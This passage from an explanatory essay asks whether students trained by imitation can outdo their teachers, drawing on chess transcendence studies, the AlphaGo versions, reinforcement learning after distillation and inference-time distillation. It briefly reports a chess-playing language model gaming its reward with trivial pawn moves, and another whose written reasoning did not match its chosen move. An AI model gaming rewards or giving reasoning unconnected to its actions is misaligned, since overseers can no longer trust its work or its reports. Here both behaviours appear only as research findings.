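The method is also far from being able to copy how AlphaZero learns. The student needs the teacher's weights as input, and its layer has to be 110 numbers wide to handle 36 of them. By Byrnes's count, AlphaZero's network has 30 million weights, so the same design would need a layer about 90 million numbers wide and tables with some 8 × 10¹⁵ entries, nearly all of them zero. This still would not be enough, because AlphaZero's network is not a simple weighted sum and needs a more complicated update. When Liang and Lai tried a second teacher and left the student to do one calculation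 itself, it no longer learned the exact rule.

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) studied students that have to keep track of everything inside the context window. They proved that a frozen transformer can imitate a broad range of learning rules to any desired accuracy for a fixed number of decisions, H. But the number of layers in their construction can grow in proportion to H. If the student's choices differ from the teacher's by at most ε at each decision, its expected score is at most B × H × ε below the teacher's, where B is the highest possible score. For this bound to guarantee a loss of no more than 1% of B over 1,000 decisions, ε must be at most 0.00001.

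They also trained transformers to copy three teachers. One calculated the best sequence of questions to ask before giving an answer, one was a version of UCB, and the third was *Q-learning*, the method behind the deep Q network, with a table of estimates in place of the network. The transformers copied all three closely. When the interaction lasted longer than in training, the copy of Q-learning deteriorated more than the other two.

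Wu and colleagues suggest a likely reason. The first two teachers can summarise their experience by adding up evidence, and a transformer can add many items at once. In Q-learning, each update uses estimates from earlier updates, so the chain of calculations grows with every step. AlphaZero's learning works the same way, over vastly more steps. The comparison covers only three small examples, but it fits the view that frozen transformers can copy learning best when the order of the experience hardly matters.

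### Cutting the record short

Byrnes proposed a simple experiment to distinguish copying a skill from copying a way of learning. The experimenter stops recording the teacher well before it reaches its best performance, trains the student on this shortened record, and then lets the student continue in the same environment with its weights frozen. The teacher would keep improving if left running. A student that has copied only the teacher's skill should level off near the best performance in the record, while one that has copied the teacher's way of learning should keep improving beyond that level.

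Byrnes suggested this when a reader offered a counterexample, the 2023 paper *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* by Louis Kirsch and colleagues. One of its graphs shows a student far outperforming its teacher over the first few dozen episodes. But the researchers had trained the student on a history that skipped episodes and so covered a much longer run than the graph shows. That history probably included much better performance by the teacher later in the run. The reader conceded that the graph could not show whether the student had outperformed everything in its training data.

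Laskin and colleagues came close to such an experiment when they filled a student model's context window with the play of a half-trained teacher. The student improved on that play until its own was nearly perfect. However, it had trained on complete learning histories for other goals in the same room, so it had already seen examples of successful play. A clean test must cut every training history short, including those from similar tasks.

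The student should also be compared with the best episodes in the record, because it can beat the teacher's average just by leaving out the teacher's random mistakes. Results should be reported separately for students with frozen weights and students whose weights change. If only those whose weights change kept improving, Wyeth's future learner would look more plausible, but Byrnes's claim about frozen networks would stand.

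None of the studies described here cut all the records short in this way. The experiment would take little compute in a small environment like Dark Room, but it would not be very informative, because there is little left to discover once the student has found the goal. A board game on a small board would be better, because a teacher stopped halfway would still have many stronger strategies to find.

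## Can a copy become better than its source?

A student can become better than its teacher without copying how the teacher learns. Sometimes leaving out the teacher's random mistakes is enough. The student can also go on to learn from results, such as wins and losses, that don't depend on the teacher's judgement.

### Outvoting the mistakes

Suppose 101 chess players choose between two moves. Each picks the right one 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average about 61 are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 51 are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time.

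If the players all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, like each of its members. In real groups, the mistakes partly overlap. Suppose all the players share a misconception that makes them wrong in 30% of positions, and each is right 86% of the time in the rest. Each player is still right about 60% of the time overall, but the majority can be right at most 70% of the time. Voting makes results worse when each player is wrong more often than right. If each of 101 players independently has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

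A network trained by behaviour cloning on many players' games can provide a vote of this kind. For each position, it learns roughly how often players choose each move. If it picks moves at random in those proportions, it plays like a random member of the group, but if it always picks the most probable move, it plays the group's most popular choice. A setting called *temperature* controls this. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 changes nothing, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first move's probability to 0.66, and a temperature near zero makes that move practically certain.

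In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess games from Lichess. They trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the text of game records, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each network then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish.

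At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator's expected result is the average of its sources' results, so it cannot beat the best of them. The ratings are somewhat indirect, because the researchers first rated the weakened Stockfish versions through games against the Maia programs. That step adds an uncertainty of about 50 points, much less than the gains.

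Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the network's winning chances by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the move they choose most often is usually sound.

The network with a rating cap of 1500 did not exceed that rating. In a sample of games, Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices in positions occurring more than 100 times varied less when the cap was higher. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, whereas players rated 1500 have more weaknesses in common. This fits the arithmetic, but the evidence comes from three caps and from positions mostly in the opening and endgame. They also caution that removing errors does not show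 that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Putting together what different sources know

When there are many possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most voters are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. About 20 experts agree on the right answer to a typical question. If the other 80 spread their answers over 40 alternatives, each alternative gets only about two votes.

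Experts who share misconceptions can still teach a model more than any of them knows if they write mostly about their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 70%. If each writes about their own field 80% of the time, a model that imitates the text exactly scores 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), even at a temperature of 1. If both write equally often about both fields, the model also scores 70%. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model became almost perfectly accurate when enough experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

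A harder test used questions that no expert could answer alone. For example, a question might ask where a book's author was born, when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows where that writer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that individual experts could answer. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that required combining experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60% right. Even these answers only combine facts that some expert already knew, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover discovering new skills.

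### Go with and without human games

A vote among players cannot produce a move that none of them would consider, but the result of a game gives feedback that doesn't depend on the players' beliefs, because the rules determine who won. People in the basket-building chains had similar feedback when they could weigh the rice a basket carried. The AlphaGo programs show that such feedback can take a student far beyond its human teachers.

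AlphaGo's first versions learned to predict expert moves and then improved through games against themselves. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. In each position it ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by its network, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search better. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned partly by imitation, but the moves it imitated came from its own search.

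Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), compared the versions in one tournament at five seconds per move:

| Version | How it learned | Elo | Processors used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's method | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
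| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play from random moves | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to copy human players. It predicted their moves 60.4% of the time, more often than AlphaGo Zero ever did, and it played better at first. But AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

Master started from human games and beat top professionals 60 games to none, so such a start need not limit a program to human strength. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, then beat Master 89 to 11. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, so the result doesn't show whether the human games held it back.

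Training AlphaGo Zero without human games took a great deal of computation. Its final version played 29 million games over 40 days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. That is about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, about 30 times the estimate given earlier for training the chess network on Stockfish's evaluations. OpenAI aims for accuracy within a factor of two or three. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the cost at roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments. OpenAI gives no figure for Master, so it is unclear how much compute the human games saved.

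### Examples first, then rewards

Every finished game of Go has a winner, so even random play produces some success to learn from. A language model facing hard problems may fail almost every time, as Tang and colleagues' small chess model did before it copied worked examples. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the better ones. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, only about 0.8% of problems produce any success. If imitation raises that chance to 10%, about 57% of problems do.

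Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied in April 2026 how the examples affect the reinforcement learning that follows. Their student was a general language model with 7 billion weights, which originally gave a legal chess move only 8% of the time. In each of a series of experiments, it trained on 15 million tokens of one kind of example and then practised on about 8,000 problems with rewards based on Stockfish's evaluations. They ranked its legal moves from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best, so random legal moves average about 0.5:

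| Examples in the first stage | Legal moves after practice | Average rank before practice | Average rank after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model's worked answers | 73% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| A chess search written out in sentences | 67% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| The best move alone | 93% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| The best line, four to six moves long | 85% | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The four students chose about equally good moves before practice, but the examples they had copied made a large difference afterwards. The student that had copied written-out searches did worst, which is surprising because Searchformer had gained so much from copying searches. One likely reason is that so much of the search text consisted of stock phrases, and copying steps helps less when most of the text is filler. A smaller model trained on the search text soon predicted 71% of the tokens almost with certainty, compared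 with 29% for the best moves.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a student bad habits. When a student practised only choosing moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 34% to 82%, but the average rank of its legal moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52. More than half of its moves were trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, apparently because these were a safe way to earn some reward. Practising all four of the study's tasks, which included listing a piece's legal moves, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

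The best student trained on 120 million tokens, first mostly on best moves and then mostly on best lines. Practice raised the share of its moves that were legal from 54% to 98%, and their average rank from 0.58 to 0.83. Of the moves it mentioned while reasoning, 90% were legal after practice, up from 47%. But it did poorly in games against OpenAI's o3 model, possibly because its training had included few opening positions.

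A student trained mainly on single best moves did nearly as well, with an average rank of 0.82, but its written reasoning often had little connection to the move it chose. In one example, it wrote about moving its king or a rook and then moved a pawn. Students that copied whole lines mostly kept their reasoning consistent with their moves. The rewards depended only on the move, so they did not penalize a mismatch learned in the first stage.

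Imitation can also limit a student by making it repeat the teacher's choices too consistently. A student that copies the teacher's move 99.9% of the time tries an alternative only about once in 1,000 attempts, and may never learn that the alternative is better. To guard against this during its own training, AlphaGo Zero used random numbers for a quarter of the weight it gave to possible moves at the start of each search, so that moves the network rated poorly still had a chance.

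### New ability, or better use of an old one?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the original models scored higher when k was large. The original models already produced the trained models' solutions some of the time, but distillation could give a model new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

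Training can improve a model's results on a single attempt but reduce the range of problems it can solve, so the original may do better when both are given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these chances to 90% and zero. With one attempt at each problem, its average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts at each, the original almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

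High values of k can overstate the original model's ability. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of producing the right answer within 1,000 attempts. Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, which the study also covered, so they probably don't explain the whole result.

Other researchers report real gains in ability. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on varied tasks. On some tasks the starting model failed in every attempt while the trained one succeeded. Gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for combining two operations. It learned to combine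 more than two, which imitation on the same problems did not teach it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can produce new ability when it uses a *curriculum*, a sequence of problems that usually runs from easier to harder.

A curriculum that starts with short problems matters because a model may solve a long problem too rarely to learn from the rewards. Suppose a solution takes ten choices and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, so practice on that problem alone would be hopeless. It would solve a problem with only two such choices about once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to start learning. If practice on short problems eventually raises its accuracy on each choice to 90%, it would solve the long problem about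 35% of the time.

The solution to that problem had some probability from the start, but it would be misleading to say that the original model could already solve it. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero could already play superhuman Go when its moves were random. A better test is whether the original would find the solution in a realistic number of attempts. The evidence suggests that short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly improves reliability, while long training on a well-chosen range of problems can add abilities. The April 2026 chess study is consistent with either effect, because it did not report how well its students did before practice when given many attempts.

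### When the teacher gets the same help

A student can also appear to beat its teacher because the test was unequal. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the teacher and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini as the student on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They recorded the teacher on 500 tasks. At each step of a new task, a search program found similar moments in these records and put them in the student's context window. The student then proposed an action three times. If the proposals differed, the teacher took that step.

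In the main results, the teacher alone succeeded on 89% of the 134 test tasks, while the student system succeeded on 96% at about two-fifths of the cost. The paper's appendix reports 94% for the student system, and the same for a control in which the teacher received the same kind of examples from its own records. The examples helped both models, but the main comparison gave them only to the student, so its higher score did not mean it had become the better model.

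The teacher also helped the student on about 4% of steps during the test. Without that help, the student scored 87%, slightly below the teacher without examples. Sarukkai and colleagues then trained the student's weights on the demonstrations, and this version scored 94%. So a student can beat the teacher's unaided score by imitation, but on this test the teacher could make the same gain from its own records. The examples came with a note that their episodes had succeeded. If the researchers kept only successful episodes, the collection contained feedback about results as well as the teacher's behaviour.

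On AppWorld, a harder set of tasks that involve services such as email and calendars, the student system scored 66% and the teacher 83%. The gap was five percentage points on the easiest tasks and 28 on the hardest.
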